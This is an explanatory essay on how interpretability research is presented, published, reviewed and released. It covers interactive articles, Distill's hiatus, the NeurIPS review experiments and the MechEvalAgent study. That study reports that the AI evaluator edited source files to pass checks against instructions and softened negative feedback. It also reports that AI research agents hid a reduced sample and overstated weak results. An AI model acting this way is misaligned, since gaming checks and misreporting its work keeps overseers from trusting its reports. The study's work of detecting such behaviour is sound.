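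Neuronpedia (Lin, 2023) saves more work because it hosts the figures as well. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Anthropic and several philanthropic organisations. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Readers can also test the feature on their own text. Each page has a permanent link, and authors can embed the page in their articles, so an author whose model is already on the site may not need to write any code. As of 2026, Neuronpedia also hosts the interface for attribution graphs.

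By default, these pages show the feature's strongest examples first, and selecting examples this way misled people about neuron 221 in BERT. An author who embeds one of these pages should add a few examples from lower in the activation range. It is also safer to include a static image of the page in case the site changes.

### What readers do with them

Distill published one of the few public figures on use. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened the notebooks linked from its articles, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with notebooks. This implies roughly 200,000 viewers. Presumably, a smaller share went on to run an experiment in a notebook.

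More detailed evidence comes from Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*. They put three interactive articles online and recorded how far people scrolled and which controls they used. Two were about music, and one explained dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes UMAP. The figures below are for desktop readers, apart from the number of visits:

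| Article | Total visits | Median time | Reached the end | Use of the interactive parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythm | 10,000 | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm |
| Dimensionality reduction | 7,055 | 116 seconds | 76% | 59% of those who finished opened a further algorithm |
| Tuning a guitar | 55,193 | 78 seconds | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings |

Most people who came to the rhythm article played the rhythms. Readers did use interactive figures, but mainly the ones central to the article. In the guitar article, only 14% clicked a button to hear a more advanced tuning technique, and 2% adjusted it. The article on dimensionality reduction ended with buttons that revealed details of three algorithms, and 41% of the readers who got there never clicked to see another algorithm, so, as Conlen points out, they finished the article without reading all of it.

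The same article had a slider that changed how the software arranged a collection of artworks. The authors hoped readers would move it and then inspect the artworks to see what had changed. Most never touched it, and only about 5% went back and forth between the two. A figure where readers adjust a threshold and then examine the resulting circuit may have the same problem, since it requires the same two steps.

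People on phones left sooner, after a median of 20 to 41 seconds, and used the controls less. The articles were designed mainly for larger screens, which explains part of the gap. In the guitar article, which worked best on phones, 34% of mobile readers still tried to tune the guitar.

Authors shouldn't hide evidence that the main claim needs, or evidence against it, behind a click. If a circuit fails on some prompts, a menu that opens on a successful prompt and lists the failures further down will mislead most readers, even though the author has technically disclosed the failures. It would be fairer to open on a typical prompt and show a failure beside it.

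These logs are limited evidence because they record clicks rather than understanding, and because the researchers didn't compare the articles with static versions. All three articles also used software that Conlen had developed. People who found a guitar lesson on social media may behave differently from researchers reading about a circuit.

### Whether they help people learn

The evidence on learning comes mostly from education and journalism. Conlen reviewed 60 interactive articles with Fred Hohman and others, and they connected common designs with experiments on how people learn. One of the better-supported designs has readers predict a result before they see it. In some New York Times charts, readers draw the line they expect and then see the real one. In experiments, predicting first improved people's recall of the data. Quizzes also help people remember, especially if they are shown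 the right answer afterwards.

Other designs have less support. Researchers still disagree about whether animation conveys information better than a well-designed static graphic. In one study, people preferred pages that change as they scroll or step through them over static articles, but the study found no significant difference in engagement between the two. In another, people understood a story better as a slideshow than as a long scrolling page.

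Hohman told the journalism site Storybench that interactive techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". That seems a fair summary of the more positive studies, but Conlen acknowledges that the case for interactive articles assumes that they help people learn, and that whether they do may depend heavily on the design. Evidence that quizzes help readers therefore doesn't show that sliders do.

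Asking readers to predict a result before they see it would suit interpretability well, because some of its results are surprising. A figure on the name-copying circuit could ask how much the model's preference for the right name falls when readers ablate all the Name Mover Heads. Many would guess that it disappears. Seeing that it falls by only 5% would give them a reason to read the explanation about backup heads, and they would probably remember the result better than if they had read it in a sentence. This figure needs only one question and one button, so it is much less work to build than a browser for thousands of features.

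### The case against

The most serious objection to interactive articles is how much work they take. Conlen and his co-authors say that making one is closer to building a website than writing a blog post, and often takes longer than an academic paper. It requires design and programming as well as writing, and few researchers are good at all three. Distill's editors offered to help authors with the skills they lacked, and found that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article, not including the authors' own time. The editors were volunteers with research jobs. When the journal had published only 12 papers, they admitted that they had ended up severely over capacity.

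Better tools can reduce the programming. Conlen's Fidyll generates an interactive article, a slideshow, a video and a static document from one source file. In three test cases, it reduced the amount of code, not counting text, by 82–90% compared with writing each format separately in his earlier language. This may overstate the reduction somewhat, because Fidyll generated the longer versions, and a person might have written them more briefly. Lines of code are also a poor measure of the hours spent deciding what the figure should show.

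All these estimates date from before AI coding agents became common. An agent can now write a heatmap component or convert a notebook's output for the web, so the programming probably takes much less time. Agents are likely to save less time on the rest of the work, because someone still has to choose the default view, check that the page shows the same numbers as the experiment, and fix the page when it breaks. Checking may take longer for an author who didn't write the code. If interactive figures become easy to produce, they will be weaker evidence that the author took care over the explanation.

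Conlen warns that changes in web technology can also break interactive pages within a few years. The Parametric Press, an online magazine that he and Hohman founded, responded by saving a complete archive of every article on the day it came out, which readers can download and replay without the original website. This works for data computed in advance, but it can't preserve a figure that sends the reader's prompt to a model on someone else's server. Fidyll's static documents avoid the problem by including extra images of the important states that readers could have reached with the controls. These images also help people who have trouble with moving graphics, although descriptions for blind readers need separate work.

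Incentives also discourage interactive articles, because reviewers and hiring committees mostly count papers, and reviewers usually expect PDF. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* says that researchers often get no credit for other kinds of work until they wrap it in a "proxy paper", which doubles the effort and divides readers' attention. Distill tried to solve this by being a proper journal for such work, but it has been on indefinite hiatus since 2021. Some readers do value the format, though that doesn't help a student who needs a conference paper. When Anthropic published its 2025 papers as web pages with interactive diagrams, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was delighted not to get PDFs.

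A student in that position can first write the static paper with all the evidence, then consider whether readers would gain from seeing more cases. They probably wouldn't if the claim rests on a single number or a simple comparison. If it rests on five features chosen from thousands, a link to the other features lets readers check whether the five were cherry-picked, and setting this up on Neuronpedia may take an afternoon.

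## Blog post, lab website or conference paper

Conferences require a PDF, so a researcher who wants interactive figures has to publish them on the web. The choice of outlet also affects how soon others can read a finding, who checks it first and whether an employer will count it as a publication.

### What each outlet offers

| Outlet | Length and format | Delay | Checks before publication | Authors' names |
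|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | No limit; text, images and links | None | Whatever the authors arrange | Visible |
| Lab website | No limit; interactive figures possible | None after internal checks | Colleagues | Visible |
| Preprint | No limit; usually PDF | Days | No peer review | Visible |
| Workshop paper | Usually short; PDF | Weeks or months | Light review | Often hidden from reviewers |
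| Conference paper | About nine pages plus appendices; PDF | Months, and longer after a rejection | Several reviewers and a more senior "area chair" | Hidden from reviewers |

Conferences are the slowest option. Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in May 2021 learned the decision four months later, and those whose papers were rejected had to start again elsewhere. NeurIPS also won't review papers longer than nine pages, excluding references and technical appendices, according to its 2026 template. Submitting can create other duties. Authors with four or more ICML submissions had to review other papers unless they had an exemption, according to ICML's *Peer Review FAQ* (2026). In return, authors could require their own reviewers to follow the stricter of two policies on using language models, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* (2026).

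Some recent changes at NeurIPS suit interpretability. In April 2026, NeurIPS announced that authors could label submissions by type of contribution, such as "Negative Results" or "Concept & Feasibility". This may help with reviewers who would otherwise treat a paper as a failure because its hypothesis was wrong, though they may still not value it. Authors can also submit to a journal that reviews papers year-round, and some will still get to present their papers at the conference. NeurIPS's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (2026) lists 88 such papers, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

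Other researchers can cite a write-up from any of these outlets. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, cites conference papers, preprints, Anthropic's web articles and even tweets. NeurIPS also treats preprints like published papers when deciding which earlier work authors should compare with their own. According to its 2025 FAQ, authors didn't have to compare their work with papers that appeared online after March 1 of that year. Researchers can therefore post a preprint to establish that their finding came first, without waiting for reviewers.

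Employers and universities are harder to satisfy. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda says that a first-author paper at a top conference can meaningfully boost someone's career, especially if it is one of their first one or two papers. He thinks doing good work that people respect matters more, at least in AI safety. He prefers writing blog posts, but acknowledges that he is in a more fortunate position than many of his readers.

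### Distill's attempt to make unusual formats count

The web journal Distill tried to give authors the freedom of a blog and the career value of a journal. Its co-founder Chris Olah had felt he lacked both. In a farewell post on his personal blog, Olah (2017) wrote that people had read his articles more than two million times, but that explaining other people's discoveries often felt "illegitimate". He hoped a journal would get this kind of work recognised as an academic contribution, and he contributed $25,000 to a prize for the best of it.

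Olah also wanted a neutral place to publish. He argued that readers give the owner of a personal blog too much of the credit, while an organisation's blog excludes outside collaborators and often plays down the individual authors. His blog's success had also made it hard to share a quick thought, because he felt that every post had to be as good as the earlier ones.

In 2020, Distill started its most important experiment for interpretability, a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. The editors chose this format because they thought the natural subject for a write-up was one circuit or a small family of features, which was less than a normal machine-learning paper would cover. They also invited experts from neighbouring fields to add critical commentary. Anyone could suggest an article in an open chat channel. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and an editor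 who wasn't involved settled disagreements.

The editors asked readers to treat the articles as "early stage exploratory research", and admitted that the format might be terrible. The thread grew to nine articles, including *Zoom In*. Short articles let the researchers publish a finding about curve detectors without first explaining the whole network, whereas conference reviewers would probably have asked for more in each paper. Readers could also see how each article contributed to a larger project.

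In July 2021 the editors put the journal on hold. They explained in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that they had founded it as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. If a journal published interactive articles and explanations, they had reasoned, the authors would get academic credit and more people would produce them. After four years they no longer believed this, for two reasons:

- **The journal didn't change how institutions judged the work.** Open-minded institutions took a good web article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones remained unconvinced.
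- **The lack of a venue wasn't what held authors back.** The main obstacles were the effort these articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required.

The editors offered impressions rather than data, but later academics' descriptions of the Circuits thread fit the first reason. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it "a series of blogposts by OpenAI researchers", and use the same word for articles that Anthropic published itself. The thread was less formal than a full Distill paper, but it appeared in a journal with editors, and they evidently still didn't see it as a journal publication.

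Being a journal also made the editors' other work harder. They considered mentoring authors their most important behind-the-scenes job, and spent dozens of hours on some articles. But an editor who had championed an author still had to accept or reject the article. Editors often gave enough help to deserve co-authorship, which would have made them judges of their own work. They also wrote many of Distill's articles, because few other people had the skills. Critics saw this as a kind of corruption, so the journal turned away several articles by editors that the team thought would be valuable to readers. The volunteers burned out, and reviews became as slow as at an ordinary journal.

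### The case for self-publication

The editors concluded that most papers would be better self-published. Authors can publish quickly, choose any format and write about subjects that don't fit an existing journal. The editors also thought that self-publication creates better incentives. In formal review, the authors care most about the result but have little control over the process, and overworked reviewers have no particular reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments can organise the process themselves, and the colleagues can focus on helping because they don't have to accept or reject the paper.

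Distill's editors conceded that peer review can stop false or irreproducible results, save readers from papers that aren't worth their time, and give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere. It can also make competing groups respond to each other's criticisms, and hiding authors' names may make decisions fairer. But they doubted that journals were an effective way to get these benefits. They pointed out that most papers interest only a handful of researchers, who are often the same people a journal would ask to review them. They would rather concentrate on important and controversial papers, because in their experience reviewers work much harder when they think a review matters.

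This argument is strongest for authors who already have good colleagues. A member of a large lab can ask several experts to look for mistakes, while a student working alone may not know any. Friends may also be reluctant to tell an author that the main claim is wrong. Self-publication therefore removes a barrier for everyone, but established researchers have a much better substitute for formal review.

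Anonymity also matters most to people without a reputation. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which itself argues for an open archive, describes a controlled experiment at the WSDM 2017 conference. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions significantly more than reviewers of the same papers who couldn't. Readers of a lab's website always see the lab's name. They may reasonably trust a group with a good record, but they may also give a weak result from a famous lab more attention than a strong one from a stranger.

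### A lab that publishes its own work

Five months after Distill stopped, Anthropic's interpretability team opened its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team wrote there that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill, because it thinks interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles. Instead, it copied the researcher David Ha, who creates a separate website for each research project. Distill's editors had recommended this approach as neutral, since such a site belongs to neither an author nor an institution.

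Anthropic's version is less neutral, because one lab's team runs the site. It has some of the disadvantages of the organisational blogs that Olah criticised in 2017, though it lists individual authors and allows collaborations with other institutions. The lab controls what appears and when. Outside researchers can check the results and criticise them elsewhere, but they can't block an article or require another experiment before it comes out. Other companies also publish on their own websites. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, applies Anthropic's method to a case where the mechanism was already known.

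This freedom helps readers because an article can be as long as the evidence requires. The site also publishes videos, exercises and informal notes, and labels many of them so readers can tell a note from a paper.

Since May 2023, the team has also published small collections of results called Circuits Updates. Some results are early work that will lead to a longer article, while others are minor points that the team is unlikely to turn into a paper. In the introduction, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. This request has stayed the same since at least the August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The team called the updates monthly in September 2025 but had dropped the word by May 2026.

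The main result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 concerns two features that both responded to green things and made green-related words more likely. When the researchers suppressed the first, the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from "green" to "red", but suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature fed into later features for writing colours as numerical codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

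The researchers then tested whether these later features help predict which feature will affect an answer. They made 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked a language model to rank each group. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.446 with the usual feature descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the later features. The researchers call this a modest improvement and say the problem is "far from solved".

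This is a useful result to share, and conference reviewers would probably have wanted more than 10 groups. But the post's title, "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior", is a stronger claim than the numbers support. Someone who sees only the title in a list of links won't see the request to treat the result as preliminary. Writers of informal posts can avoid this problem by putting "preliminary" or the size of the test in the title.

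Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 uses the format differently, as a short introduction to a full paper. An ordinary SAE lists the active features for every token, which can mean thousands of features for one short conversation. The researchers instead averaged the model's activations over a whole turn (everything the user or the assistant writes before the other replies) and trained an SAE on the averages. A language model judged that the new features described a turn more completely 77% of the time. They were worse at picking out a particular turn from 10 random ones, scoring 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE. Readers can learn both results in a few minutes and decide whether to open the paper.

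Both posts name a colleague who edited them. This is a sensible check, but the editor works for the same organisation and readers can't see what changes the editor requested. The Transformer Circuits Thread also still publishes long articles, including one in July 2026 on which of Claude's internal representations the model can report on and control.

### One method in two formats

Two groups published very similar work on SAEs within weeks of each other in 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* as a web article. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, released it as a preprint, and presented it at ICLR in 2024.

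Bricken and colleagues had room to study one small model in great depth. Their article is many times longer than the main text of a conference paper and includes detailed case studies of individual features and a browser for looking up the rest. Cunningham and colleagues had to fit their argument into a few pages. They used automated scores to compare SAE features with other ways of dividing up a model's activations, then used the features to find what caused a model's answers on the name-copying task. Readers who suspect cherry-picking will learn more from the browser. The conference paper is a quicker way to find out whether SAEs beat the alternatives.

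Both attracted attention, but the web article seems to have had more influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both when they explain what an SAE is, but when they describe what set off a "flurry of followup work", they cite only Anthropic's article and then list 11 later studies. They also say that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the field, so the lab's reputation may explain the difference better than the format does. The right people still noticed the less famous paper. By August 2024, Cunningham was a co-author of a post in Anthropic's Circuits Updates.

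### What researchers lose by staying on forums

Interpretability researchers who publish only on forums may not reach the people who know most about their subject. Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, were examining the internals of language models well before the mechanistic interpretability community took an interest. Their popular workshop on the topic began in 2018, and their main conference, ACL, added an interpretability track in 2020.

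According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community came largely from outside NLP, and many of its members were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI safety argued against academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this work existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

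As a result, the newcomers sometimes rediscovered old methods or credited the wrong people. For example, Nanda's guide to the field attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with SAE features in 2025. A reviewer who knew the probing literature might have asked for a random-network control in the first SAE papers that lacked one.

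This is a good argument for getting criticism from outside one's own circle, but peer review provides it only if the paper reaches the right reviewers. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic interpretability researchers have begun submitting to general machine-learning conferences but still mostly avoid specialised NLP venues. An overworked reviewer at a general conference may not know the older work either. Wherever the work appears, an author can email two people who know that literature.

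### How reliable is conference review?

NeurIPS has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its program chairs sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger test from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

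They chose 10% of the submissions at random, copied each one, and randomly divided its reviewers and area chairs between the two copies. The committees didn't know about the experiment. The authors learned of it just before the first reviews arrived and had to respond to each committee separately. At that point, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
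| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Both committees rejected, or the authors withdrew | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7%, so if they had chosen papers at random, they would have disagreed this often:

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35.1%

They therefore did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. A more widely quoted figure counts only accepted papers. One committee accepted 206 and the other 195, so the share of acceptances that the other committee would have reversed was:

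203 / (206 + 195) ≈ 50.6%

Random decisions would have reversed 77.3%. The results were similar to those of 2014, when the committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in the final comparison (43 of 166).

Acceptance is partly luck, but it is still evidence that other reviewers would like the paper. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49.4% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 14.9% for a paper that the first committee rejected. A rejection is weaker evidence than it feels like, especially for a borderline paper. The committees also disagreed about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for oral presentations and spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

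The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. Two committees could agree to accept a false claim, or disagree about a correct one because one found it more interesting. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about papers that had split the committees, the chairs said in 48% of the responses that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

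The 23.0% figure also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. On the other hand, some authors replied carefully only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which may have made the decisions less consistent than usual.

Huang (2026) says in *The Review Lottery* that the 2014 and 2021 tests are still the only direct measurements of how often two committees disagree. He uses public ICLR scores to simulate a second committee, and estimates that the two would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The real rate may be somewhat higher, because his method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, when the measured rate was 26.6%.

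In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at the criticisms in the 2021 reviews instead of the decisions. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually find. Four reviewers would therefore find only about a quarter of them, even if they never repeated one another. Only about a third of the criticisms from one committee also came up in the other. The researchers also used a language model to check criticisms against the final version of the paper under review. Of the criticisms that could be checked this way, the paper clearly contradicted 18%, though some of those may have been right when the reviewer made them.

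These numbers matter for interpretability because a small detail can decide whether an experiment worked. An author shouldn't assume that an ablation is sound just because three reviewers didn't object to it. But the studies don't show that self-publication is more reliable, since they didn't measure how many mistakes forum commenters or lab colleagues find. Commenters have caught problems, such as the missing toy-model experiments in the *Fact Finding* posts. But a post that nobody reads closely goes unchecked, whereas a conference at least assigns several people to each paper.

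### Publishing in two forms

Authors can use more than one outlet. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends spending most of a project doing the best science possible and working out how to make it appeal to a conference only near the end. If any change made for the conference makes the paper noticeably worse, authors can undo it before uploading the paper to arXiv, the main public server for machine-learning preprints. For example, they could restore a clear account of a failed experiment that they had shortened to fit the page limit.

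This works for changes in presentation, but not for every change. If a reviewer asks for a stronger baseline and that baseline beats the new method, the authors can't leave that result out of the preprint because they preferred the earlier story. They should also say how the versions differ. Otherwise, one reader may cite a number from the preprint while another finds a different one in the conference paper, and neither will know which is correct.

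A companion post can include the practical details and hunches that the paper leaves out. It can also come first, as it did with Nanda's work on grokking, so that readers' comments can improve the paper. Each version should link to the other, and the post should state which claims have passed review. Otherwise, a reader who finds only the post may assume that reviewers approved the hunches too.

Posting before review can weaken anonymity, because a reviewer who searches for the topic may find the authors' names. The WSDM experiment suggests that knowing the names would help famous authors more than unknown ones. Rules on public preprints also vary. ACL's rules discouraged some interpretability researchers from submitting there until ACL dropped them. A newcomer might therefore send the draft privately to a few experts first and post it after the decision, unless getting early comments or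 establishing priority matters more.

Workshops are another compromise. Their reviewers are often specialists, and authors can present partial results. Many workshops don't formally publish what they accept, so authors can usually improve the work and submit it to a conference later. ICLR has also run a reviewed track for blog posts, where authors who prefer writing for the web can get some formal recognition.

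A student with one solid result about a circuit could reasonably write a workshop paper, then submit a conference paper and publish a short companion post. A researcher with a secure job and a two-page observation could publish it as a blog post. Turning it into a conference paper would take months and might require adding claims that the observation doesn't support.

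## Releasing code and correcting the write-up later

After publication, other researchers may want to try a finding on another model, check a number that looks odd, or build on the result years later. They usually need more than the text to do this, and they sometimes find that the text is wrong.

### What a reader needs to re-run a finding

Nanda recommends sharing code because a paper always leaves some ambiguities that the code can settle. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he asks authors, if they have time, to check that the code runs on a fresh machine, write a README with links to the model weights and datasets, and create a notebook that shows how to run the key parts.

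Testing on a fresh machine matters because an author's computer contains packages, files and settings they have forgotten. A simple test is to rent a clean machine, follow the README word for word, and fix every step that fails. Ideally, a colleague who has never seen the code does this.

Even code that runs may give different numbers if the reader has a slightly different model. Lan and colleagues want auditors to specify the model checkpoint (the weights saved at one point in training), the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the random seeds, the hardware, the code version and the exact evaluation set. Authors can make this easier by listing these details in the README. If the model is closed, as Claude 3.5 Haiku is, outsiders can't repeat the experiment, so it helps to reproduce at least one key result on an open model.

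Authors should release their data and the rule they used to select it. Readers can't tell from a file of 500 prompts whether the author sampled them at random or kept only those the model got right. Sentences used to compute average activations for ablation are also part of the data.

The notebook should reproduce the key result, preferably in a few minutes and from saved activations, so that readers without much computing power can run it. The notebook is most useful if readers can also change the metric, the ablation or the prompts, since a circuit's score can depend heavily on all three.

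### What one study found by running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested how much an evaluator can learn by running the code behind interpretability research. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Code. It reads the plan and report, runs the code and fills in a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items. The items cover coherence (whether the plan, results and conclusions match), reproducibility, and generalizability (whether the finding holds in at least one new case). To test replication, one agent repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report, and another compares the results.

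The evaluator ran three times on each of 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten by repeating known results such as the name-copying circuit and ten by investigating open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were repositories by human researchers. Failing a single item in any run counted as a failure. By that rule, 80% of the outputs failed on coherence, 93.3% on reproducibility and 10% on generalizability.

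The results for individual items give a better idea of what went wrong:

| Problem | Outputs affected (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Key results have no error bars or significance tests | 24 |
| Some code stops with an error | 22 |
| Some code doesn't correctly do what the authors describe | 20 |
| Some code repeats other code | 19 |
| Replicated numbers differ by more than 5% | 11 |
| Replicated conclusions differ | 1 |

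The reproducibility figure therefore comes mostly from faults in the code. These faults don't always make the result wrong, since agents often fixed a crash in a later block and repetitive code can still give the right answer. "93% failed on reproducibility" is accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that 93% of the findings were false. The replication reached a different conclusion in only one case, though it may have been a somewhat lenient test because the replicating agent could see the plan and therefore the hypothesis.

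All 24 outputs that failed on coherence also did so mainly for one reason, which was that they lacked a measure of uncertainty for their key results. These were all 20 of the agents' outputs and four of the ten human ones.

Some individual problems were more serious. An agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the replication produced 0.72. The agent's code showed that it had used only the first 20 examples, which it hadn't disclosed. If this was an ordinary correlation across 20 examples, its 95% interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the difference is less worrying than the failure to report the sample. Another agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit for the name-copying task, though the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two experiments described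 in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

Human judges using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed, including the unreported sample of 20. In one case, an agent claimed that a neuron had an effect across a whole multilingual task, but the number came only from the translation part.

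Bai and colleagues then restricted what the evaluator could use:

| Agreement with the human judges | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluator | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Code available but not run | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The report was nearly enough for judging coherence. Agreement fell sharply on the other two dimensions, mainly because the restricted evaluators marked far too many items as failing. This is good evidence that an AI can't tell whether code works by reading about it, but weaker evidence about human reviewers, who may make the opposite mistake and assume that unseen code is fine.

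The study has other weaknesses. The human judges were three of its authors, and only one of them judged each output, so we can't tell how often two humans would have agreed. They also rated the quality of the evaluator, which they had helped create, at least 4.7 out of 5 on each dimension. Two of the paper's charts imply that the evaluator found about 68 extra problems instead of 51.

The high agreement is less impressive than it looks because the humans passed most items. If each problem was one failed item, an evaluator that passed everything would have disagreed with the humans 87 times, compared with 71 (20 + 51) for MechEvalAgent. Better evidence for MechEvalAgent is that it caught 77% of the problems the humans found, since an evaluator that passed everything would have caught none.

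In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files, but it still tended to avoid giving negative feedback. Authors could still use such a tool to check their own repository before releasing it. It took about an hour on a human-written repository, compared with 3.35 hours for a person, and a missing file or crash it reports is easy to confirm by hand.

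### Two confident accounts of the same network

A dispute over small networks that learn group operations shows that working code doesn't settle what a result means. A group is a set whose members can be combined, under a few rules, to give another member. Examples include addition modulo 113 and S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The networks receive two rearrangements and predict the combined one.

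In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks using representation theory, which turns each member of a group into a matrix, so that combining members becomes matrix multiplication. They proposed an algorithm based on it that would work for any finite group. After examining the networks' outputs and weights and running ablations, they concluded that networks "consistently learn this algorithm".

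In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same set-up for S5 and for rearrangements of six objects. They concluded that the networks instead sort rearrangements into cosets, which are bins such as "everything that moves object 5 to slot 2".

Suppose a network needs to know whether object 5 ends up in slot 1. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to some middle slot, and the second moves the contents of some middle slot to slot 1. Object 5 reaches slot 1 only if those two middle slots are the same. A neuron can check this by giving the five possible middle slots the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one rearrangement and the opposite values for the other. The two values cancel only if the slots match. There are 25 combinations of object and slot, and the answers for all of them together identify the combined rearrangement. (The real networks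 need extra neurons, because a neuron of this type outputs zero for any negative total as well as for an exact match.)

Stander and colleagues also ran causal experiments, said they had completely reverse engineered the network, and published their code. ICML accepted both papers, a year apart.

The two groups studied the same architecture and task but disagreed. Representation theory led researchers to look at matrices, while a histogram of a neuron's inputs showed a few discrete values that lined up with cosets. Both patterns were real, and a test result that fits one explanation doesn't necessarily rule out the other. Stander and colleagues write that understanding why the interpretations differed took extensive effort, and that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident even in such a simple setting.

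In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both papers had overlooked. In their main example, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. When the objects are rearranged, the matrices from the first account swap these vectors. A neuron measures where a swapped vector lies along a fixed direction. Since there are only five vectors, the neuron can take only five values, which produces the bins from the second account.

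Wu and colleagues then used the explanations to prove how accurate each network is. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and calculates a minimum accuracy. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Without an explanation, it could try all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. A good explanation should make the proof faster, because the symmetries it identifies make some checks unnecessary. The guaranteed accuracy should still be close to the true one.

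For S5, they turned their explanation into a proof that runs three times as fast as checking every pair of inputs. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the proof may be too loose. They call their account "a step towards unifying" the previous ones, which is appropriately modest.

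Nanda was confident about a small network's algorithm in a 2023 paper, but he turned out to be wrong. He now warns that even complex predictions, such as those based on his algorithm, can come true for the wrong reasons. But he gives this warning in a guide to writing papers, which people who look up the 2023 paper may never see.

### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues open their June 2026 proposal with this dispute. They argue that interpretability needs continuous reviewing in addition to peer review, so that researchers can criticise and revise a claim at any time. Their system has three components:

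1. A shared platform would collect replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished work that don't fit in papers. Other researchers could comment on them or continue them.
2. The community would turn good practices from the platform into guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence.
3. Auditing tools would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

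Much of this reviewing already happens, but it is scattered across forum comments, chat servers and social media. For example, a forum commenter retested the name-copying circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, but wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. A reader of the conference paper would probably never find this comment or learn whether anybody answered it.

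Lan and colleagues cite precedents from three other fields. In biology, MIAME (2001) specifies the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. In medicine, GRADE is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. In software engineering, High Integrity C++ is a set of coding rules for systems such as cars and aircraft. MIAME seems the easiest to imitate now, because researchers can agree on what to report before they agree on what counts as a good explanation. Lan and colleagues don't present evidence on how much any of the three improved its field.

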